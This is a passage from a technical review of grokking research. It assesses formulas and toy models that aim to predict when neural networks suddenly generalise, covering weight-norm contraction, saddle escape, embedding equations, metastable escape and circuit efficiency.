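Both constants come from ten runs with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a modulus of 97. The threshold of 2,501 is the median value of V when test accuracy first reached 50%. A typical transformer at these settings had a V of about 11,800 at memorisation, which gives a delay of about 3,080 steps.

Truong and colleagues then applied the formula to 46 other runs. Its mean error was 17.7% on the 26 runs that used the same task and transformer but other learning rates and weight decays. The delay varied 41-fold across these 26 runs. Adding eight runs with a network without attention raised the mean error to 18.0%, and adding 12 runs with other moduli raised it to 23.3%.

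The last two results are weaker evidence about new situations than the preprint's labels, "cross-architecture" and "cross-task", suggest. Four of the ten calibration runs already used the network without attention. The other "tasks" are all modular addition, and the individual errors vary widely around the average.

| Modulus | Median steps to grok | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | 8,100 | 69.5% |
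| 67 | 4,800 | 45.9% |
| 89 | 2,900 | 9.5% |
| 113 | 2,600 | 28.0% |

The error arises partly because the threshold depends on the modulus. It was 1,203 for a modulus of 53 and 3,345 for 113. Even with the right threshold for 53, the formula gives a delay of only about 3,600 steps, less than half the true value. Something other than the norm delays grokking in these networks, perhaps the small training set of about 1,100 pairs.

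### How close this comes to a forecast in advance

To use the calibrated formula on a new run, a forecaster needs the two constants from earlier runs, the learning rate, the weight decay, and the norm at memorisation. At the calibration settings, networks memorised their data by about step 200 and grokked at about step 3,000, so the forecast would be ready about 7% of the way to grokking. It predicts when the jump will happen instead of only warning that one may. Of the methods described so far, this comes closest to forecasting the jump in advance.

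The formula still lacks some of what a forecast needs. Truong and colleagues already had the results of all 46 runs when they tested it. The formula gives a date for any network that memorises its data at a norm above the threshold, but they included only runs that grokked, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms. They also give no interval around the predicted date. An earlier attempt in the March preprint estimated the delay from three quantities known at memorisation, with a mean error of 34.6% over 60 seeds.

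The norm may contribute less to these predictions than the derivation suggests. In the one-layer transformers, the ratio of the threshold to V at memorisation stayed close to 0.2 across 15 settings. If this ratio is constant, the logarithm is too, and the formula reduces to a fixed number divided by ηλ. A forecaster could then scale the 3,000 steps from the calibration settings in inverse proportion to ηλ, without measuring anything inside the network. For a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 1, this predicts 30,000 steps, and the observed median was 35,600. Across the nine settings in the 26-run test, such predictions differ from the median times by about 23% on average.

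Measuring the norm thus reduces the error modestly, from roughly 23% to 17.7%, but the simpler rule makes its prediction before training starts. Neither figure shows whether the formula can predict which seeds will grok sooner. Truong and colleagues report that grokking times vary by about 20% between seeds at the calibration settings, so a formula that predicted only the average for each setting could have an error of this size.

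### Stopping the fall in the norm

If grokking depends on the falling norm, stopping the fall should prevent grokking. In the May preprint, Truong and colleagues tested this by rescaling the parameters of three networks after every step to keep V at its value at memorisation. In three more networks, they switched off weight decay at memorisation. None of these six networks grokked within 30,000 steps, but three unmodified networks did within about 4,000.

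A third intervention did not fit the formula. Shrinking all the parameters by 10% at memorisation lowers V by 19%, which should make grokking happen about 420 steps earlier, but the median network grokked 80 steps later. The 95% confidence interval runs from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. This just excludes the predicted speed-up, though there were only three pairs of runs.

Truong and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the parameters also have to change direction. Multiplying all the parameters by the same number changes the size of the network's scores but, to a good approximation, not which answer scores highest. A network that gives wrong answers on the test data will therefore keep giving them if its parameters only shrink. The researchers measured the angle between the current parameters and those at memorisation, and found that it was about 47° when networks grokked and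 about 12° at the end of runs that never did.

The angle at grokking varies regularly with the modulus. Truong and colleagues used the angle of 73° for a modulus of 53 to calculate that it should be 43.5° for a modulus of 113, and they measured 44.3°. They also present a proof that a minimum angle is necessary, which treats the network as linear near the memorised solution. By their own worst-case estimate, this approximation could be off by about 1,450 in the units of the network's scores. A typical wrong answer needs a correction of only about 800, so the proof doesn't guarantee any minimum angle. No formula yet predicts when a network will reach the angle at which it groks.

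### Holding the norm at different levels

In the June experiment, Truong and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing test with a range of norms, and networks grokked at all of them. They held 16 networks without attention at each of several multiples of the natural norm, which is the norm at which such networks grok when trained freely. The median times for addition modulo 59 at a learning rate of 0.001 were as follows.

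| Held norm, relative to the natural norm | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Up to 1.25 times the natural norm, the time followed

T_grok ∝ e^(7.6ρ),

where ρ is the held norm relative to the natural one. Each additional 10% of norm therefore roughly doubles the time. Beyond that range the time grows more slowly than the formula predicts. The exponent was similar for moduli from 41 to 71, but about twice as large in a one-layer attention network, so researchers would need to measure it again for each network design.

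Grokking at every norm can be reconciled with the evidence for a threshold if the network makes hidden progress at every norm, but much faster at low ones. Progress would then speed up so steeply as the norm falls that most of it would happen near the end of the fall. Networks that start from different norms would finish at nearly the same one, which would look like a threshold even though nothing special happens there.

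The three networks with a frozen norm in the May result were at about twice the norm at which such networks normally generalise. The delay at that norm could easily exceed 30,000 steps, so freezing the norm may have postponed grokking rather than prevented it.

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the parameters once and then let training continue freely, the norm soon returned to its usual path, and the median grokking time varied by a factor of only 1.2 across starting levels from 0.70 to 1.30. A single measurement of the norm is therefore informative to a forecaster only if the rest of the norm's path is predictable.

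The natural norm depends on the training settings. It was about 49 with a weight decay of 3, 55 with a weight decay of 1 and 63 with a weight decay of 0.3. It also rose with the modulus. A threshold calibrated at one setting is therefore somewhat wrong at another, even for the same network design.

### A regression on the training settings

An alternative is to skip the theory and fit grokking times directly to the training settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, did this with networks without attention on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The study covers 384 combinations of settings, with one seed each, and 297 of the runs grokked within 150,000 steps. The fitted formula is

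T_grok ∝ H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the width of the network and D is the share of the table used for training. It explains 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the grokking time, or 82% with extra terms for interactions between the settings and for the task.

Under the contraction law, the exponents of η and λ should both be −1, so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. In Kataria's formula, doubling it divides the grokking time by only about 1.6. The standard errors of the fitted exponents are 0.04 and 0.05, too small for chance in the fit to explain the difference.

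Part of the difference may arise because the formulas predict different quantities. Kataria fitted the total number of steps until generalisation, which includes the time needed to memorise the data. In the March experiments, between weight decays of 0.1 and 1, the delay after memorisation fell with an exponent of about −1.1, but the total time fell with an exponent of only −0.8, because memorisation took up about half of the total at a weight decay of 1. Leaving out runs that had not grokked by step 150,000 also makes the dependence look weaker, because it removes some of the longest times, mostly at low weight decay.

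The share of the table used for training has the strongest effect in the regression, and doubling it cuts the grokking time by a factor of about four. The contraction law has no term for the amount of data, which can affect the predicted delay only through the two norms. Yet in the June preprint, the norm at grokking hardly changed with the training share, and among 14 runs that Kataria examined more closely, the norm at memorisation had no detectable relation to the grokking time (a rank correlation of 0.06). The speed at which the norm fell was a better predictor. Truong and colleagues used a training share of 40% in all their May experiments on modular arithmetic, so their test couldn't have revealed this gap in the formula.

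The regression does support one part of the contraction account. In all 14 runs, the norm was lower at grokking than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The square of this ratio is about 0.18, close to the 0.2 that Truong and colleagues found for V. This agreement is valuable because Kataria works independently of Truong and colleagues.

Kataria also conjectures that the memorised solution is stable below a weight decay of about 1, so longer training would not lead to grokking. Nearly all networks grokked at or above that value, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But all ten March transformers with a weight decay of 0.1 grokked, and networks that had not grokked when training stopped at step 150,000 might have grokked later.

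### Grokking without a falling norm

The contraction formula divides by the weight decay, so it gives an infinite delay when there is none, but the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. In their June preprint, Truong and colleagues describe several other pieces of evidence against the norm as a general cause of grokking. Golechha reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was rising. After their study of oscillations, Notsawo and colleagues found that pressure towards sparse or low-rank parameters can also produce grokking, and that the norm often grows as the network generalises. Minegishi and colleagues found a sparse network that generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm.

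The March and May preprints include a theorem that a delay requires the norm to be higher at memorisation than after grokking. The theorem assumes that weight decay is shrinking the network. These cases show that grokking can happen when that assumption is false, so they don't contradict the theorem's algebra. A forecaster would need to check the assumption before trusting the predicted date.

Sparse parity is a milder case. In 15 runs from March, Truong and colleagues found that the norm rose between memorisation and the end of training, and that the networks generalised as soon as they had memorised. This fits the theorem, but sparse parity can also show a delay. Barak and colleagues obtained grokking on the same task when they reused a small training set and added weight decay. In the June preprint, sparse parity networks also grokked at a consistent norm, but holding the norm higher did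 not reproduce the full delay seen in modular addition.

LayerNorm, which many transformers use to rescale the activity inside the network to a standard size, creates a more practical difficulty. If the parameters feeding into it double, LayerNorm largely cancels the change, so their norm has little direct effect on the network's answers. In a one-layer attention network with LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied by 15% to 17% between training shares. Only the norm of the final layer, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the scores, stayed within 3% to 5%. Holding any one group of parameters at a higher norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two. When Truong and colleagues removed LayerNorm, the total norm again had an exponential effect on the delay.

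The one-layer transformers in the May preprint did have LayerNorm, and the formula still predicted their delays from the total norm. This may be partly because the training share was constant and partly because ηλ had the dominant role. Lyle and colleagues propose that the delay depends on the size of each update relative to the size of the parameters. On this view, a large norm slows grokking even with LayerNorm, because a step of a given length turns a longer parameter vector through a smaller angle. The June results suggest that this explanation is incomplete for networks without LayerNorm. With the norm held fixed, an eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the grokking time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

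The evidence therefore supports the calibrated law only for small networks learning modular arithmetic with AdamW, with a fixed training fraction, a modulus close to the one used for calibration, and a weight decay between about 0.1 and 2. Three of the four studies come from one group, and the fourth study's results match theirs on the fall in the norm but not on the exponents.

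## Models in which the time of the jump can be calculated

The contraction formula takes its threshold from earlier runs. For some simpler networks, researchers can instead solve the equations of training, or at least work out how the length of the plateau depends on the starting weights, the data and the task. Most of these networks have no practical use, but they show what determines the length of a plateau, and a forecaster can then ask whether any of these factors can be measured in a real network.

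### Deep linear networks

A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with no nonlinear step between layers. It can represent only what a single matrix can, but it trains very differently from one. The preprint *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) traces the exact account of the plateaus and jumps in a linear network's training to 2014 work by Saxe and colleagues.

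The account splits the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together in the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are suitably aligned, the modes do not interfere with one another. In a two-layer network, each mode then behaves like a tiny network with two weights, a and b, and the product u = ab is the amount of the mode that the network has learned. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so if they start equal,

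τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant, inversely proportional to the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀ and levels off at s:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)).

It reaches half its final height at

t_half = (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.0001, a mode with s = 2 reaches its halfway point at about 2.5, and one with s = 1 at about 4.6. A network that has to learn both goes through the following values.

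| Time | Amount learned, s = 2 | Amount learned, s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 2.49 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.005 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The stronger mode comes first because a larger s makes it grow faster. Smaller starting weights delay both modes and widen the gap between them. With u₀ = 0.00000001, the half-way times are about 4.8 and 9.2. The jumps look sharper because the plateaus are longer, but they take just as long as before. A mode always takes τ ln(9)/s to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength.

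A forecaster could predict jumps very well in this model, because the strengths are properties of the training data and are available before the first step. The half-way formula works from any later moment if the current u replaces u₀, and measuring u wrong by a factor of two shifts the predicted time for s = 1 by only 0.35. The forecast also includes which mode will be learned and that the loss will fall by s²/2.

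### From saddle to saddle

When all its weights are zero, a linear network with two or more layers is at a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some directions lead downhill. A network with small starting weights begins near this saddle and moves away slowly. After learning the first mode, it may pass near another saddle, where the first mode is fully learned and the second is still near zero. Each saddle appears as a plateau on the loss curve.

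*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to fully connected, convolutional and attention networks. It describes how networks first learn solutions that need few units, where a unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, leave the saddle at zero. Along the best escape route, one direction dominates the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, so at least twice as strong at layer 16. Bantzis and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that the network then visits a series of saddles. Rawal and DeWeese also cite a theory by Kunin and colleagues that predicts the order,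 timing and size of successive jumps in two-layer networks with small starting weights.

Rawal and DeWeese calculate how long the first plateau lasts in a deep network with smooth nonlinear neurons. They start the first r layers with weights of a small size ε and the other layers with weights of ordinary size. The plateau's duration also depends on Γ, the length of the average of y × x over the training data, where x is the input and y the correct output. Γ measures how much of the correct output a linear rule could predict.

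| Small layers, r | Escape time is proportional to | Effect of reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/Γ | none |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ | 1.5 times as long |
| 3 | 1/(εΓ) | 10 times as long |
| 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | 100 times as long |

The time of the jump depends on how many layers start out small, because the signal has to pass through every one of them. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor. In the linear example, the time depended only logarithmically on ε, so errors in ε had little effect. With three or more small layers, the dependence is stronger, and a relative error in ε produces an equal or larger relative error in the predicted time.

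Γ is a sum of vectors, so parts of the target can cancel. Suppose the target consists of two equally strong features and the inputs vary equally in all directions. If the features point the same way, Γ is twice the contribution of one. Γ falls to half that value when the angle between them is 120°, and to about a twelfth of it at 170°, which makes the plateau nearly twelve times as long even though neither feature is weaker. Rawal and DeWeese rotated two features against each other in simulations, and the delay grew as the vector formula predicts.

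They also tested the law on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). For a given r, they set the missing constant using one MNIST condition, and their predictions for the remaining conditions, including those on CIFAR-10, agreed closely with the results. This is a fairer test than most in the field, because Γ is calculated directly from the training data. But the law predicts only "escape", the moment when the signal through the small layers reaches a small fixed threshold, and accuracy may not visibly jump at that moment. The theory also covers only networks with a single output, trained on squared error.

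### Targets that a linear rule cannot pick up

The escape law requires Γ to be above zero. For sparse parity, Γ is exactly zero because no single input is correlated with the label. Modular addition has the same property over the full table. For any first number, each possible answer occurs exactly once, and the same is true for any second number, so neither number alone gives any information about the answer. Rawal and DeWeese note that if a network escapes at all in such a case, weaker, higher-order effects drive the escape on a different timescale.

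The information exponent, which Ben Arous and colleagues introduced in 2021, describes how high the order has to be. It applies when the input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers and the target is f(z), where z is the projection of x onto a single unknown direction. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. The exponent k is the lowest degree above 0 with a nonzero coefficient. It is 1 for f = z, 2 for f = z² and 3 for f = z³ − 3z. For f = z³ it is only 1, because z³ is the sum of z³ − 3z and 3z, and the network can start by learning the 3z term.

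To learn f, the network has to turn one of its own directions towards the unknown one. Let m be the overlap between them, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for a perfect match. The degree-k part of the network's output has a correlation with the target proportional to m^k, so the slope that the network follows is proportional to m^(k−1). Leaving out constants,

dm/dt = m^(k−1).

The relevant weights in the simplified sparse parity network obey the same equation. A random direction in d dimensions starts with an overlap of about 1/√d, and the time to reach an overlap of 0.5 is as follows.

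| Information exponent | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese found the same pattern (no growth, logarithmic growth, then a power law) for the number of small layers, since in both cases a small quantity multiplies itself. The delay is even longer in practice, because a network trained on one new example per step must take small steps to average out the noise. Ben Arous and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed then grows roughly as d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for larger k.

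Leap complexity (Abbe et al., 2023) applies to targets that depend on several inputs or directions. The target is written as a sum of products, and the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. For example, if each input is +1 or −1, the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input and the network can use the terms it has already learned to find the next. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, and the parity x₁x₂x₃ on its own has a leap of 3, because the network must learn all three inputs at once. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the number of training steps grows as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1, where d is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 steps for a leap of 2 and a million for a leap of 3, up to a constant factor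 that the theory doesn't supply.

According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which examines where networks learn parity features, this work described how a network picks up features one after another as it moves between saddles, and showed that gradient descent on parities is about as fast as possible for a method that learns only from correlations. A long plateau on such a task is therefore hardly a flaw of the particular network, and changing the design would not remove it.

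Writing down the expansion of the target requires already knowing the solution, which was also the problem with the key frequencies. A forecaster could try to find the first non-zero term from data, but this is about as hard as learning the target. If that term involves three inputs out of 1,000, there are 166 million triples to check for correlation with the label.

### Grokking as a set of equations between embeddings

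Unlike the models described so far, the toy network in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, includes memorisation, in a rough way. The network adds two numbers by looking up an embedding for each, summing the embeddings, and passing the result to a decoder that returns the answer. The decoder can memorise anything, but whether the network generalises depends on how the embeddings are arranged.

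Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 = 14, and the network is tested on 5 + 9. If the embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector in both cases and gets the new sum right. The training data enforce some of these equalities. If the decoder always gives different answers to different vectors, it can fit two training pairs with the same answer only if their embeddings have the same sum.

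With enough such equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced. Take the numbers 0 to 3 and suppose that 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 are the only training pairs with equal answers. The embeddings 0, 1, 5 and 6 satisfy that equation, but they place 0 + 2 at 5 and 1 + 1 at 2, so a network trained on one of these sums will not get the other right. Adding 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 to the training data supplies a second equation, and only evenly spaced embeddings satisfy both. In general, p numbers need p − 2 independent equations.

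Ordinary addition of ten numbers has 55 different pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set provides enough equations, and it rises steeply around a training share of 0.4, or 22 pairs. When they trained real networks on this task, the time needed to arrange the embeddings also grew sharply near 0.4. The critical share should be much lower for a hundred numbers, which require 98 equations but have 5,050 pairs.

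The same equations also give a time. Liu and colleagues replace the true loss with a simpler one, the sum of squared violations of the equations. Under gradient descent on that loss, each independent part of the violation decays exponentially at its own rate, and the slowest rate, λ₃, decides when the arrangement is complete. With learning rate η, the slowest part shrinks by a factor of e every

n_h = 1/(λ₃η)

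steps, and the embeddings were close to their final arrangement after about three times n_h. Below the critical share, λ₃ is usually zero and the predicted time is infinite. Just above it, λ₃ is small and the delay long, which fits the steep rise in grokking times that Power and colleagues saw as they removed training data.

This is attractive for forecasting because λ₃ depends on which pairs are in the training set, and a researcher can calculate it before training starts. Training sets of equal size have different values of λ₃, so the theory could in principle predict which of two runs will grok first, which a formula based only on training settings cannot do. Liu and colleagues compared predicted and actual times across training sets of many sizes and found only qualitative agreement. They attribute the mismatch to the decoder, which the simplified loss leaves out. The decoder matters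 in their other experiments too, where a fast decoder combined with slow embeddings leads to memorisation. The calculation also requires knowing that the toy network adds embeddings. Liu and colleagues point out that for modular addition the decoder may treat quite different vectors as equivalent, so the equations would have to change.

### A boundary that passes the last error

*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (Žunkovič and Ilievski, 2024) gives more exact results, but for a model further from real networks. In this model, the early layers have finished training and separate two classes of examples cleanly, so only a linear classifier remains to be trained.

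In their one-dimensional model, each example is a number. Positive examples lie above ε and negative ones below −ε, and they become exponentially rarer with distance. The classifier is a movable boundary b that starts too far to the right and drifts exponentially towards the mean x̄ of all training inputs. Training error reaches zero when b passes the lowest positive training example. Test error reaches zero later, when b passes ε, because unseen examples may lie anywhere down to ε. If the lowest positive training example is at ε + δ, the delay without regularisation is

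t_G = ln((ε + δ − x̄) / (ε − x̄)).

With ε = 1, δ = 5 and x̄ = 0.7, the delay is 2.9. If x̄ is 0.99, so that the boundary stops just past the last error, the delay is 6.2. The delay does not depend on where the boundary starts.

The delay still has a probability distribution, which Žunkovič and Ilievski derive exactly, because δ and x̄ depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. They also give the probability that the classifier ends with no test error at all. With two examples of each class and no regularisation, it is

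P = 1 − (1 + 2ε)e^(−4ε),

or 20% for ε = 0.1 and 95% for ε = 1. (They call this the grokking probability, although it also counts runs that generalise without any delay.) More training examples and a wider gap between the classes raise this probability and shorten the delay.

Žunkovič and Ilievski describe the moment when test error reaches zero as a second-order phase transition, with test error as the order parameter and training time as the control parameter. Close to that moment, test error is proportional to the remaining time raised to a power, the critical exponent. The exponent is 1 in the one-dimensional model and (D + 1)/2 in a second model, where each class fills a ball in D dimensions. For D = 10 the exponent is 5.5, so halving the remaining time cuts the error about 45-fold, and most of the improvement happens well before the transition. A transition in this sense also requires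 classes with hard edges, because test error would never reach zero if a few examples could lie on the wrong side of any boundary.

Typical training sets in these models show no grokking, which Žunkovič and Ilievski suggest partly explains why grokking is rare with realistic data. To produce a visible delay in the one-dimensional model, they drew a sample and then moved every example five units further from the boundary. They used a similar method for the ball model. They also trained a different kind of model to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed local rule, and report that the ball model qualitatively reproduces the distribution of grokking times in that experiment.

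### Waiting for a chance escape

In every model so far, the starting weights and the data determine the course of the run. A metastable network is stuck in the higher of two valleys and escapes only when random fluctuations carry it over the ridge between them. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes that grokking is a delayed escape of this kind.

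The fluctuations come from mini-batches. Each gradient is an average over B examples, so it differs a little from the gradient over all the data. Steps with a larger learning rate η amplify the difference and larger batches reduce it, which gives the network an effective temperature proportional to η/B. A standard law from chemistry then relates the mean escape time T to the height ΔE of the ridge:

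ln T = ln T₀ + ΔE / temperature.

The logarithm of the escape time should therefore increase linearly with B/η. If the ridge term contributes 5 to the logarithm, doubling the batch size raises that contribution to 10 and makes the mean escape time about 150 times as long.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on a linear network with three layers, 170 parameters and two modes to learn. They used a penalty on large weights that creates a separate valley for each number of learned modes. From random starting weights, the network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs. When they placed it in the valley with only one mode learned, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. From the valley with no modes learned, it took more than 10,000 epochs to reach the best solution, in two stages. In another experiment, with only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above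 the training error until the escape. This also happens in ordinary grokking, but this network never memorised its data.

The logarithms of the escape times, plotted against B/η, fell close to a straight line (R² = 0.991). But Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate, over a factor of ten, and kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test the predicted effect of batch size. The high R² is also less informative than it seems, because the same plot would give about 0.90 even if there were no ridge and the escape time were proportional to 1/η.

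The fitted ridge height was 0.15, but the direct calculation gave 0.003. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the fifty-fold difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move. The calculation also needs checking, because it puts the top of the ridge at 0.41, which does not solve the preprint's equation. The solutions are near 0.09 and 0.34. Either way, nobody could have predicted the escape times from the calculated height.

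### Random and determined timing

Even a forecaster who knew the exact ridge height could not predict when a single escape would happen. If the chance of escape is the same at every step, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the best possible forecast is that distribution. For a mean of 5,500 epochs, 90% of escapes happen between about 280 and 16,500 epochs. A network that has been stuck for 5,000 epochs has the same expected remaining wait as one that has just become stuck, and it may not change at all before it begins to cross the ridge.

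Growth along an unstable direction is also partly random, but only at the start. The random starting weights determine the size of u₀, and growth is regular after that, so a measurement of u during the plateau already includes the effect of the randomness. The size of u₀ also has only a modest effect on when the jump happens. In the linear network with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.0001, doubling u₀ makes the jump come 7.5% earlier.

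Grokking on modular addition looks more like the second case. Nanda and colleagues computed every gradient on the whole training set, so there was no mini-batch noise and the effective temperature was zero. A trapped network could not escape under those conditions, but all of theirs grokked. The jump times of Wang and colleagues varied little between seeds, which already counted against a single chance escape. A long series of small escapes could still produce such regular times, because random waits partly cancel when they add up, but it would take about 80 equal waits in a row. In sparse parity, too, much of the randomness comes from the starting weights. Ersoy and Wiesner allow that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms, so some jumps in other networks could still be chance escapes.

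A forecaster who wanted to use these models on a real network would have to supply the following quantities.

| Model | What must be known beforehand | Can it be measured in a real network? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Strength of each mode, starting size, learning rate | The strengths come from the data, but nonlinear networks have no fixed, separate modes |
| Escape from the first saddle (Rawal and DeWeese) | Number and size of the small layers, Γ, one constant | Yes, with the constant from an earlier run; useless where Γ is zero |
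| Information exponent and leap | Expansion of the target, number of inputs, constants | Only for a task whose solution is already known |
| Embedding equations (Liu and colleagues) | Training pairs, learning rate, how the network combines embeddings | The first two, yes; the third requires knowledge of the mechanism |
| Moving boundary (Žunkovič and Ilievski) | Edges of the two classes, position of the training examples | Roughly, if only the last layer is being trained; otherwise the positions keep changing |
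| Chance escape (Ersoy and Wiesner) | Ridge height, noise level | The noise, yes; the height only by fitting many escapes, and the result is a distribution |

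## Theories of competition between two solutions

A network that has memorised its training data can have almost the same training loss as one that has learned the general rule. Several theories of grokking therefore try to explain which of these two solutions a network should end up with, and treat the sudden jump in test accuracy as a change from the first to the second. Researchers can use this approach to calculate or measure how much training data a network needs to reach the general solution. The theories are much less useful for predicting when the change will happen.

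### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network learning modular addition contains two competing circuits, which are internal mechanisms that turn an input into scores for the possible answers. The memorising circuit stores the training examples, and the generalising circuit computes the sum.

After the network has fitted its training examples, it can still lower the loss by raising the scores of the right answers. This takes larger parameters, so each circuit is pushed to grow while weight decay shrinks it. A circuit is more efficient if it produces a larger score for a given weight norm. The more efficient circuit gains more from growing and loses less to weight decay, so it ends up stronger.

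Grokking occurs only if the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The network then memorises first and gradually shifts its norm to the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for each circuit, whose strengths gradient descent could adjust. The simulation grokked when both conditions held. Test loss never fell when the general table needed more norm than the memorised one, and it fell together with training loss when gradient descent learned both tables at the same speed.

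The amount of data matters because memorising requires a larger norm with every new example, whereas a circuit that computes the sum already handles the new example. Suppose the generalising circuit needs a norm of 30 to produce a certain score, however much data there is, and the memorising circuit needs 20 with 1,000 examples, 30 with 1,500 and 40 with 2,000. The two norms are equal at 1,500 examples, the critical dataset size. With fewer examples, the memorising circuit needs the smaller norm, so the network should not grok.

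Varma and colleagues measured the norm that memorisation and generalisation each need to produce a given score. To get pure memorisation, they trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. To get pure generalisation, they trained on large datasets and kept only networks in which the waves of the circular method produced over 95% of the scores. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same score, but generalising networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones, so the critical dataset size differs somewhat between runs.

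### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory led to two predictions that nobody had tested. The first is that a network that already generalises should "ungrok", or stop generalising, if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset until they generalised, then continued training them on subsets of various sizes. Final test accuracy fell sharply from near-perfect to near zero as the subsets got smaller. The drop occurred at the same subset size for every weight decay value they tried, which the theory also predicts, because weight decay penalises the norm of both circuits at the same rate.

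The second prediction is that a network trained close to the critical dataset size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage, might settle on a mixture of the two and reach only middling test accuracy, long after fitting its training data. The theory allows this semi-grokking but does not require it. Varma and colleagues trained networks with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of the addition table. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

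These experiments also bear on whether grokking shows hysteresis. The estimated critical size is well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had previously demonstrated grokking. Networks that already generalise can therefore keep doing so on smaller training sets than anyone had seen a new network learn the rule from, as would be expected with hysteresis. But Varma and colleagues suspect that many of their unsuccessful runs would have generalised, at least partly, with more training. If so, the difference between old and new networks is another long delay in generalising rather than hysteresis.

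The theory has no formula for the length of that delay. Varma and colleagues list two open questions that a forecaster would need answered: why the generalising circuit develops more slowly, and why the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote in an online discussion of it that their attempts at quantitative predictions "fell pretty flat". For example, they had expected a power law to relate a circuit's norm to its scores, as in their simulation, but nearly all their measurements seemed to contradict this. Shah said the measurements might be misleading, because a network trained on random labels may differ from the memorising circuit inside a network that groks.

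The theory also depends on weight decay, but some networks grok without it, usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues therefore consider their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself tends to favour the generalising circuit, and that weight decay adds to this tendency.

### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures a solution's complexity by the volume of parameter settings that work nearly as well, rather than by its norm. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which has no training steps. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the parameters and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that setting. Normalizing the results gives the posterior, a probability distribution over all the settings. A region can hold most of the posterior because its best setting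 fits well or because it contains many settings that fit fairly well.

The local learning coefficient, λ, captures the second reason. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Suppose a network has two parameters and the loss rises with the square of the distance from the solution. The settings within ε form a disc with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect on the loss, the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each parameter that the data pin down in this simple way adds ½, so an ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks have many parameters that can change together without affecting the output, and their coefficients are lower. (This λ is unrelated to the weight decay that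 the same letter denotes in other formulas.)

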